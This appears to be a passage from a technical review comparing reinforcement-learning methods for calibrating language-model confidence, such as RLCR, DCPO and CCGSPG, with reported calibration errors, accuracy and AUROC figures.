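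On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for RLVR. On six other datasets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its own uncertainty, without the new reward, only lowered its HotpotQA error to 0.34. The new reward mainly improved calibration. It didn't rank HotpotQA answers better than a score already available from the RLVR model's answer tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

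Ma, Wen and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with RLCR, which averaged 56.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. They argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because making right answers more likely also raises its confidence. Their method, DCPO, computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the stated confidence, and applies each only to its own tokens. The target for the confidence combines the rollout's own result with the accuracy of its group. If five of eight rollouts are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for a right rollout and 0.31 for a wrong one. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and the error was 0.258.

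*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, with stated confidence in both the reasoning and the answer. These methods improve what a model states about its confidence, but they don't necessarily make its entropy more informative.

CCGSPG, one of two other methods that work on the output distribution, changes the GRPO objective according to the model's token-based confidence. In a comparison by Ma, Wen and colleagues, the AUROC of response probability was 0.815 with CCGSPG and 0.749 with GRPO, though accuracy was about three points lower with CCGSPG. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen the signal in token probabilities as well as weaken it.

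*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct rollouts for agreeing in meaning with the others in their group and wrong rollouts for disagreeing. If this works, semantic entropy should fall on questions the model can answer and rise on those it can't. But if all the rollouts in a group give the same wrong answer, their advantages are zero, so the method can't directly correct these repeated errors, which semantic entropy already misses.
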